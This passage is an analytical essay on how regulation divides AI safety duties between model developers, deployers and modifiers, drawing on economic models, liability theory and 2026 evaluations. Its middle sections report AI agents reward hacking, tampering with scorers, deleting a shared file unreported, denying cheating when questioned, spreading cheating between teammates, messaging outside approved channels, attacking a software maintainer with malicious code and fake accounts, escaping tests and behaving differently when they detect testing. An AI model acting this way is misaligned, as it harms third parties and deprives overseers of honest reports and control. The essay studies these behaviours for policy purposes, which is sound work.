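In the fuller version of the game, each firm chooses how much to spend on performance as well as safety. Both results still hold under certain conditions. Weak downstream floors can backfire unless work on one quality makes the other so expensive that the firms would choose only one of them. The proof that floors can benefit everyone also requires that safety and performance don't reinforce each other too strongly. If they do, the market may already reward investment in both well enough. Laufer and colleagues calculated the outcome for 105,651 combinations of floors in one such game and found some that reduced safety and others that benefited both firms.

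A rule for the developer alone never backfires in these games, but a rule for both parties can if the developer's floor is too low to stop it from cutting back. In the worked case with a floor of 0.45 for the specialist, a floor of 0.2 for the developer would be enough, even though the developer usually invests 0.25, because it would earn slightly less by cutting back to 0.2.

### Several specialists

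Most developers supply many firms. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one developer and three specialists, which might serve healthcare, law and finance. When the regulator set one safety floor for the specialists alone, all three products became less safe (two of the three in an earlier version of the example). A floor for the developer alone made all three slightly safer, and floors for everyone kept this gain and also improved the least safe product. These results are only illustrative, because the theorems cover only one specialist.

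The formula for several specialists also implies that a rule can reduce the safety of products it does not cover. In a hypothetical extension of the worked case, the developer supplies two identical firms, one making a medical scribe and the other a general writing assistant. Without rules, the developer invests 0.5 in safety because it earns money from both products, and each firm adds 0.25, bringing each product to 0.75. The regulator then sets a minimum of 0.8 for the scribe only. The developer's best response is to cut its investment to 0.25, because the scribe will reach 0.8 however much the developer invests. The scribe's maker makes up the difference, but the writing assistant's safety falls to 0.5.

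So even a strict minimum safety standard may make some products less safe if it covers only one of the uses that depend on a model. This would matter for laws that target high-risk uses, since many people rely on the same models for purposes that none of these laws list.

### Where the assumptions are doubtful

The game treats safety as a single number, so a unit of safety counts the same whether the specialist or the developer provides it. This is reasonable if both firms are reducing the same error, such as a false statement about allergies. It is much less reasonable if the developer must train a model to refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon and the specialist must design a screen that helps doctors check their notes. A minimum level of total safety would let more of one make up for less of the other, even though real users could not substitute one for the other.

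If each firm's precautions make the other's more effective (joint care), the harm from a developer cutting back on precautions could be greater than it is in the game. The developer might also have less reason to cut back, because doing so would make it harder for its customers to make a saleable product. The game doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

The specialist in the game can only add safety. In practice, a firm that fine-tunes a model may weaken its safeguards, which Laufer and colleagues acknowledge and leave for further research. A rule for the developer alone would then be less reliable than it appears in the table, because the specialist might undo some of the developer's safety work.

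Another assumption is that adding 0.25 costs the specialist the same whether it starts from a bad model or a good one. The specialist therefore adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, unless a rule forces it to add more. Real firms probably find it easier to remove the obvious errors of a poor model than the last few errors of a good one. If so, a specialist would do more work on a worse model even without a law, and a weak floor would give the developer less of an advantage.

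The game also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and that no firm breaks the rules. If a software firm could sell an unsafe scribe without anyone noticing, the developer could not count on that firm to make up for any shortfall in the model's safety. The developer might then keep investing in safety to protect its revenue, or the product's safety might even fall below the floor. Floors for both firms also require the regulator to measure the model's safety separately from the finished product's.

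Buyers in the game pay more for safer products. Stanford's CRFM argued that customers can't tell safe foundation models from unsafe ones. If the same is true of hospitals choosing a scribe, the firms may have little reason to invest in safety. Laufer and colleagues note that a rule cannot backfire if the firms would otherwise have invested only in performance, because safety cannot fall below zero. Backfiring therefore depends on a market that already rewards safety to some extent, and where the market does not, even a weak rule is an improvement.

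Neither formula includes the patient. When Laufer and colleagues say that regulation can make all players better off, they mean the developer and the specialist. A harm matters to these firms only if it affects what customers will pay, so an injury to somebody outside the contract may not count at all. The safety floors that maximize the firms' profit could be far too low for patients. In the worked case, the firms' combined profit is highest when safety is 1, but a regulator that counted the patients' losses might require a higher level.

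The analysis also includes only one developer. A specialist that faced a floor of 0.45 would much prefer a supplier that still invested 0.25, since it could then earn 0.1875 instead of 0.0225. Competition between developers might therefore prevent the effect if customers could compare the safety of their models and switch easily. Laufer and colleagues leave competition on both sides of the market as an open question.

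### A rival model without backfiring

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a different economic model and reaches the opposite conclusion about weak rules. Tsoy analyses one model provider that supplies several competing firms. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice. The agencies bear the losses from such accidents, including damage to their reputation. The provider does not, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

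Providers and agencies both improve safety by collecting training data. Each agency has a safety target for its chatbot and, even without a law, makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. A legal minimum below that target therefore changes nothing, while a higher one makes the chatbot safer. In either case, the provider invests at least as much as it would without the rule.

In this model, the agencies free-ride on the provider instead, doing less when it does more. They never cut back enough to make the product less safe, so setting a minimum for the provider does not reduce safety either. But such a rule may add less safety than a regulator hopes, since some of the provider's extra work only replaces work the agencies would have done.

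Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues used a simpler cost formula and did not model downstream competition or bargaining directly. The disagreement is about what a software firm does when it receives a worse model. A weak rule gives the developer leverage if the firm would fill the gap only when required by law, but not if the firm would fill it voluntarily.

Tsoy's model still gives a reason to impose safety duties on the provider or subsidize it. The provider's safety work benefits every firm it supplies, but its fees do not fully compensate it for that benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. However, strict rules reduce profits and could cause firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market.

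This model also has significant limits, since it assumes perfect enforcement and identical downstream firms and covers fairly small, frequent errors, not catastrophes. It is therefore relevant to the missed allergy but not to a biological weapon, where software firms may have no safety target of their own and would be unlikely to fill a gap.

### When the user's job is to check

Another group of models covers who should pay after an accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the basic lesson of the economics of accidents, which is that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in reducing it. In the book's example of a bad allocation, which resembles the hospital case, the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is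 not.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, examine this problem for a developer and a professional who uses its system, such as a doctor. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the user cannot see how much it has spent. The user can pay to check the output, which reveals some but not all errors. If their decision causes harm, the user loses some reputation, whoever is liable.

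Making the user liable gives it the right incentive to check, but leaves the developer with no reason to invest in accuracy, because the developer bears none of the cost of errors and customers can't see the investment. Shifting liability to the developer gives it that reason but makes the user less careful. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that liability for the user is preferable only if it leads the user to check and checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to be used without supervision, the developer should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

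An improvement by one party can lead the other to do less. If a system becomes more accurate, users may stop checking it while checking is still worthwhile. If users get better at finding errors, the developer may respond by making a less accurate system. Better tools for reviewing notes could therefore lead to worse notes, although the model does not estimate how large this effect would be.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer is liable instead of the user if the user checked the output. This partly preserves both parties' incentives and leaves fewer cases in which users should be liable outright. The rule would be hard to apply to the missed allergy, because the doctor signed the draft note and a court would have to establish whether she had read it.

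In an earlier model by Hay and Spier (2005), which De Chiara and colleagues discuss, making users alone liable can work perfectly if they can pay for all the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. A large hospital trust may be able to pay, but hardly any customer of a language model can see how much its developer has invested in safety. Requiring developers to disclose their safety work could therefore make duties on customers more effective, if customers could understand and verify the disclosures.

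### What evidence would settle the matter

All of these results are theoretical. Laufer and colleagues used a formal model partly because they thought it impractical to test every regulatory option in the real world. In the Fast Company article, Laufer compares the problem to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own controls. The comparison explains the mechanism well, but it is hypothetical and is not evidence that real suppliers behave this way. Laufer also says the study does not measure any existing law or show whether governments should use audits, liability or taxes.

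The most direct evidence would be a record of what developers spend on safety and which tests they run, before and after a rule takes effect for their customers. Researchers would also need to measure the finished products the same way each time, because a fall in the developer's effort would not show that the rule had backfired if the software firm had more than made up for it. For AI scribes, they could repeat the kind of audit that Fox and colleagues carried out, using the same standard of review and recording which version of the language model each scribe used.

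A comparison group would be hard to find because developers often sell the same model everywhere. If a law in one country led a developer to cut its safety work, its products in other countries would be affected too, so comparing countries might show no difference even if the effect was large. It would probably be more informative to compare developers that earn much of their revenue from regulated customers with developers that earn little from them.

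Researchers could test the main disagreement between the two economic models without waiting for a new law. They could study whether software firms add checks, switch to another supplier or pass the errors on when a developer releases a version that makes more errors of some kind. Tsoy's account is more plausible if firms usually compensate, while the concern about weak rules is stronger if they do so only where a regulator insists. Data on whether customers pay more for demonstrably safer models would show whether either account has a basis in the market.

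The EU's staggered timetable allows a before-and-after comparison, but not a test of a rule that binds only the companies using models, because the duties on model developers took effect first. Colorado's new law is closer to such a rule because it exempts some model suppliers, but it sets no minimum level of safety for the product.

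## What developers and deployers can each see and prevent

The economic models assume that a developer and its customers can both make a product safer. Several tests from 2026 show, at least in part, how much each can do. They cover AI agents and chatbots, not hospital software, but some of them change one part of the supply chain while keeping another fixed, which makes it easier to see whose decisions matter.

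### The same tasks with different models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, comes closest to isolating the developer's influence. It launched on 1 December 2026 and includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

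Twenty models faced the same scenarios, with very different results:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

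Because the scenarios stayed the same, most of this difference must come from the models. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so how careful each company is cannot explain all of it. The test does not show which of a developer's decisions made the difference. A model may cheat less because its developer trained it to be honest, or because it is capable enough to finish the task honestly.

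The percentages are also rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, though chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. A hospital also couldn't read 4.1% as the share of its notes that would contain an error, because the scenarios test for cheating, not mistakes. Faisal adds that Gray Swan funds its own public tests, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private tests to AI developers.

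Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in the material it reads, but a good result on one hazard doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A law that treated "safety" as a single quality of a model would not account for this.

The results also give deployers some control by letting them compare models and choose a better one. But most safety data comes from the developers themselves, and in the missed-allergy case the software firm chose the language model, not the hospital.

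Deployers can't eliminate cheating entirely through their choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit cheating when testers questioned them afterwards. A deployer therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it did the job properly.

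### The same models with different instructions

A deployer can write its own instructions for a model, and these can also make a large difference. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating was 33.0% with ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

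That is a big improvement for a few lines of text, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and cheating increased in four. Models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for published answers less often and probing the test's infrastructure more. A deployer that monitored only web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

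Kouremetis also shows that a deployer learns little from finished work alone. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so a deployer who saw only the passes would have overestimated their honest performance by more than half.

Deployers also decide whether agents work alone or in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier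 seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests its agents one at a time would miss this effect. The company that combines the agents into a team can limit it by controlling which messages and records they share, if those controls work. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal.

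### Chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of AI answer in Google Search. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the testers analysed 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. Accuracy varied substantially between services, and answers differed significantly between English and Spanish questions.

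NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The non-profit said it got similar results on Claude's website. If that is right, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Either the safeguards worked poorly on these questions or the problem lay elsewhere, such as in the model or in how it searched for information.

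Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested several models through their developer interfaces. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless", saying the public would not ask Llama 2, a model for developers, about elections. Proof News accepted that chatbots might give different answers from the underlying models. But it pointed out that a growing number of apps and websites run on these interfaces, so voters may get the models' answers without knowing it.

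Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different users. A safeguard in Anthropic's own chatbot protects people who use that chatbot. A firm that builds a voting guide on the developer interface may have to add its own safeguards, and it can only do that if it knows which ones are missing.

Some safeguards also belong outside the model because the information they rely on changes after training. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now uses data on registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. OpenAI announced this in an update on 20 October, so the results for October cannot show how much it helped.

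A company that runs a service can also remove a risk by changing the format of its answers. States United's *AI and Elections* found that around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links, especially for election questions. This removed the risk of a summary giving voters an invented polling place, but the lists offered no guidance and did not consistently recommend official state sources.

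The election test is good evidence that services differ, but weaker evidence of why they differ. Each service combines a model with its own search tools, instructions and filters, and in several cases one company controls all of these. The comparison between Claude's website and its developer interface is more informative than the ranking of the seven services because the two differ in the product around the model.

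### The British test incident

In July 2026, during an AISI test of advanced models' cybersecurity capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. OpenAI models were also involved in attacks on "real people and organizations" during its tests, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

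Anthropic made the model, but AISI chose to run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Morris explains in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that testers may disable normal safeguards to find out what an unreleased model can do. The test environment then has to contain the risk by itself.

Either party could probably have prevented the attack. The model could not have reached the project without internet access, and a model with better judgement would not have attacked a stranger even with that access. This looks like what economists call alternative care, where one party's precaution can replace the other's. Cutting off internet access would have been the easier fix, but it would also have prevented AISI from learning how the model behaves online.

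AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The rate of attacks did not fall when the tester told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This result is less encouraging than the one Kouremetis got from strict instructions. A deployer that wants to be sure an agent stays away from something should block the agent's access to it.

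Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour. But they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising a test, in which case a deployer could learn little from it about real use. Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description attributes at least part of the fault to the model, even though AISI chose the conditions.

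Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that on the day the British incident became public, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its own models had escaped tests. In those cases the developer controlled both the model and the environment, so nobody had to divide the responsibility. Unlike AISI, an ordinary deployer such as a hospital usually can't switch off a developer's safeguards, but it decides whether an agent can read patient records, send messages or reach the internet.

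### What modification does to the developer's control

A developer can test only the model it releases, and its customers may change that model afterwards. Further training can weaken its safeguards, and Williams and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident, even when a customer trains the model on harmless material. The customer may not notice, because the model can keep its other abilities.

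Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so it would usually fall far below the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider.

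How much control the developer keeps depends on how it released the model. If customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict what they do, watch for signs of trouble and cut off their access. If it has published the weights, it can't monitor what people do with their copies or withdraw them. Some control then moves to the firm that modifies the model, because it may be better able to examine its own changes with access to the weights than through an interface.

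Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025, and many were apparently modified versions of existing ones. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

There was much less evidence of actual harm, and in 2025 Williams and colleagues called verified cases "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that it may be hard to prove a modification caused a given harm, and that journalists tend to report a product's misuse without asking whether someone had modified its model. They thought it plausible that modified image models had produced some of the sexual deepfakes in circulation, but could not confirm it.

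Gray Swan's 2026 results add only a little. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, but two closed models cheated more often, so publishing the weights does not make a model cheat. The figures describe the models as released, so a firm that trains one further would need to test it again. Researchers have shown fairly well that modification can weaken safeguards, but not how often it leads to injury or loss.

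### Three options for modified models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for lawmakers to deal with these risks, which they could also combine.

Lawmakers could place duties directly on firms that modify models. A regulator could then step in when a firm made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the original developer to act. But the rules would cover many small firms, some of which lack the money to comply or the access to find out what they have changed. If many of them had to write safety cases, there might be too few experts to write them and officials to check them.

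Lawmakers could instead make the original developer guard against harmful modifications. The developer might have to test how its model behaves after likely changes, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, or watch for prohibited training. Several developers already do some of this. But the regulator could not act against whoever modified the model, close monitoring threatens customers' privacy, and many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models. A developer might also evade a ban on certain training data by having a subsidiary do the training, unless the law held the parent company responsible.

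The remaining option is to pass no new rules on modification. Governments could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing negligence law applies. This would spare firms from rules against speculative risks. But small firms might ignore the guidance, and injured people would struggle to prove who had been careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend that countries start with guidance. Once a country regulates developers at all, they recommend requiring developers to consider how customers might change their models. Developers would have to identify modifications that could make the risk unacceptable and add safeguards where feasible. They could also leave a safety margin for likely changes, so that a model that is only just safe enough on release would not pass.

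Regulators would meanwhile investigate whether modified models were causing harm. If enough harm continued despite these measures, the case for duties on some modifiers would be stronger. Williams and colleagues sketch a test for choosing them:

1. The original model must already be subject to regulation. Otherwise the modifier has no duties.
2. A modifier of such a model has duties if it significantly altered the safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly.
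3. It also has duties if it has another reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. The developer may have warned against the change, the modified model may be much better at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the modification may have used a great deal of computing power.

A modifier that meets the test would have to register with the authority and describe the model, the changes and its plans. It would also have to show that its changes do not make the risk unacceptable, or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or using the model only in a restricted environment. In a footnote to their earlier draft, Williams and colleagues allow an exemption where the original developer has shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

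Another footnote suggests setting the computing-power limit very high at first, for instance at a tenth of the threshold that brings developers under the rules. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 10^24. The scribe's maker in the earlier example used about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP to fine-tune its model, roughly 1/24,000 of that limit. It would therefore have duties only if it knew it had weakened the safeguards or had some other reason to expect serious danger.

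This protects small firms well, but it leaves a gap when a firm weakens safeguards by accident and never finds out. A firm that doesn't test its modified model is less likely to have reason to believe anything is wrong, so the rule could reward firms for not testing. The original developer's duties could narrow this gap if they include publishing which changes are risky, because a firm that makes one of those changes can hardly claim it didn't know about the risk.

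### Staying within the original safety case

Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that modifies a model could sometimes show that its changes leave the original developer's safety case materially intact, instead of writing its own.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer measures how much a model knows about dangerous subjects on a scale from 0 to 100 and considers anything above 60 unacceptable. Its model scores 40. The developer estimates that ordinary modifications could raise the score by up to 15 points, so it expects modified versions to score no higher than 55. Its safety case depends on this estimate, on customers not training the model on hazardous material, and on the original filters staying on.

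A software firm then fine-tunes the model on clinical notes. To rely on the developer's case, the firm would have to record its changes, confirm that both conditions still hold and repeat the test. If the model now scored 42, the developer's argument would still work, and the firm would only have to add a short supplement to the developer's documentation. If it scored 58, the model would still be under the limit, but the developer's estimate would no longer cover it. The firm would then have to make its own argument that the model was safe, add safeguards or restrict the model's use.

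This approach depends on the developer stating its conditions and margin clearly. Williams and colleagues also want developers to supply or recommend suitable tests, which may be difficult for the most sensitive tests. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. A modifier might need the developer or an outside laboratory to run such a test for it.

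Small tests also cannot prove that a model's behavior hasn't changed. If a firm modified Claude Opus 5.5 and the new version cheated in 7% of runs, that would still fall within the confidence interval for the original's cheating rate, 1.2% to 7.8%. The firm couldn't tell whether the modification had no effect or made cheating much more common, and it would need more runs before it could claim to be within the safety case.

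Even a valid safety claim covers only the hazards in the original safety case. A changed model can be no more useful for making weapons than it was before, but worse at recording patients' allergies. English rules require the AI scribe's supplier and the hospital to produce separate safety cases, which would have to address the risk of recording errors.

### Duties without access to the evidence

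When a deployer has to explain what went wrong, other companies may hold most of the evidence. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* discusses cases in which an AI filter rejects a job applicant, an AI-assisted credit score leads a lender to decline an application, or an automated system closes a customer's complaint. EU law increasingly makes clear which organisation has the duty, but that organisation often cannot reconstruct the decision.

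Many companies log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but often don't record the model version, the full instructions, the documents retrieved, the settings or any processing of the output. A supplier may also update a hosted model, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without a record of the changes, it may be impossible to tell which version produced a disputed result.

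For the missed allergy, the evidence would probably be spread across the supply chain as follows:

| Evidence | Party most likely to hold it |
|---|---|
| The signed note and the doctor's corrections | Hospital |
| The recording and transcript, if anyone kept them | Software firm |
| The instructions, template and automatic checks in use that day | Software firm |
| The exact version of the language model | Developer, and perhaps the software firm |
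| Tests of how often that version invents details | Developer |

The hospital could prove that the note was wrong and that the doctor signed it, but it could not tell which component had failed. It might therefore retrain its doctors when the fault was in an update.

The AI Act's duty to keep logs would not solve this, even for a high-risk system, because it covers only logs the deployer controls. A hospital could comply and still have no logs from the first stage of the process.

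The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, cited by Reed and colleagues, argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. By that standard, requiring the hospital to explain the error makes sense only if someone else must supply the evidence. A review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned of a similar gap in banking, where a regulator may be unable to tell who was responsible for a decision made by AI.

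More logging would help, but reconstructing how the allergy was missed would require keeping recordings of private medical consultations, and the longer these were kept, the more damage a leak could do. A hospital could reduce the risk by keeping recordings for a limited time and storing version numbers and settings for longer, since these contain nothing about the patient.

### How to measure where control lies

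The most useful experiment would change the model and the set-up separately. For AI scribes, researchers could run the same recorded consultations through two language models, each with and without an automatic check against the transcript. The invented results below show how they could interpret the share of notes with a serious error:

| Invented result | Old model, no check | Better model, no check | Old model with check | Better model with check |
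|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control lies mainly with the developer | 10% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Control lies mainly with the software firm | 10% | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Both have to act | 10% | 9% | 9% | 2% |

Gray Swan's published comparison varies only the model. Kouremetis varied both the model and the instructions, and found that some models got worse under instructions that helped most others. This is a reason to test models and instructions together, because nobody could have predicted the result from a developer's average or from a deployer's good experience with another model.

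Testers could ask a chatbot's model the same questions on the same day through both the developer interface and the company's own product. Recording the model version and active safeguards would make a dispute like the one over Claude's election answers much easier to resolve. For modified models, testers could run the same safety tests before and after the change, repeating them enough times to detect a small decline.

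Such tests still measure behaviour under test conditions, and the results may be misleading if models can detect those conditions. Reports of real incidents would help check the results, but only if they recorded which model the product used, whether anybody had modified it, what access it had and which safeguards were on. Williams and colleagues want regulators to investigate whether modified models caused reported harms, which is impossible without that information.

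Researchers would also have to measure the money and time that prevention takes, because the party with the most control is not always the one that can prevent a harm most efficiently. In the scribe experiment, they would need to know how much the developer spent on the better model, how many products would benefit from it, and how much clinic time the check took. A check that added one minute to each of a doctor's 30 daily appointments would take half an hour a day.
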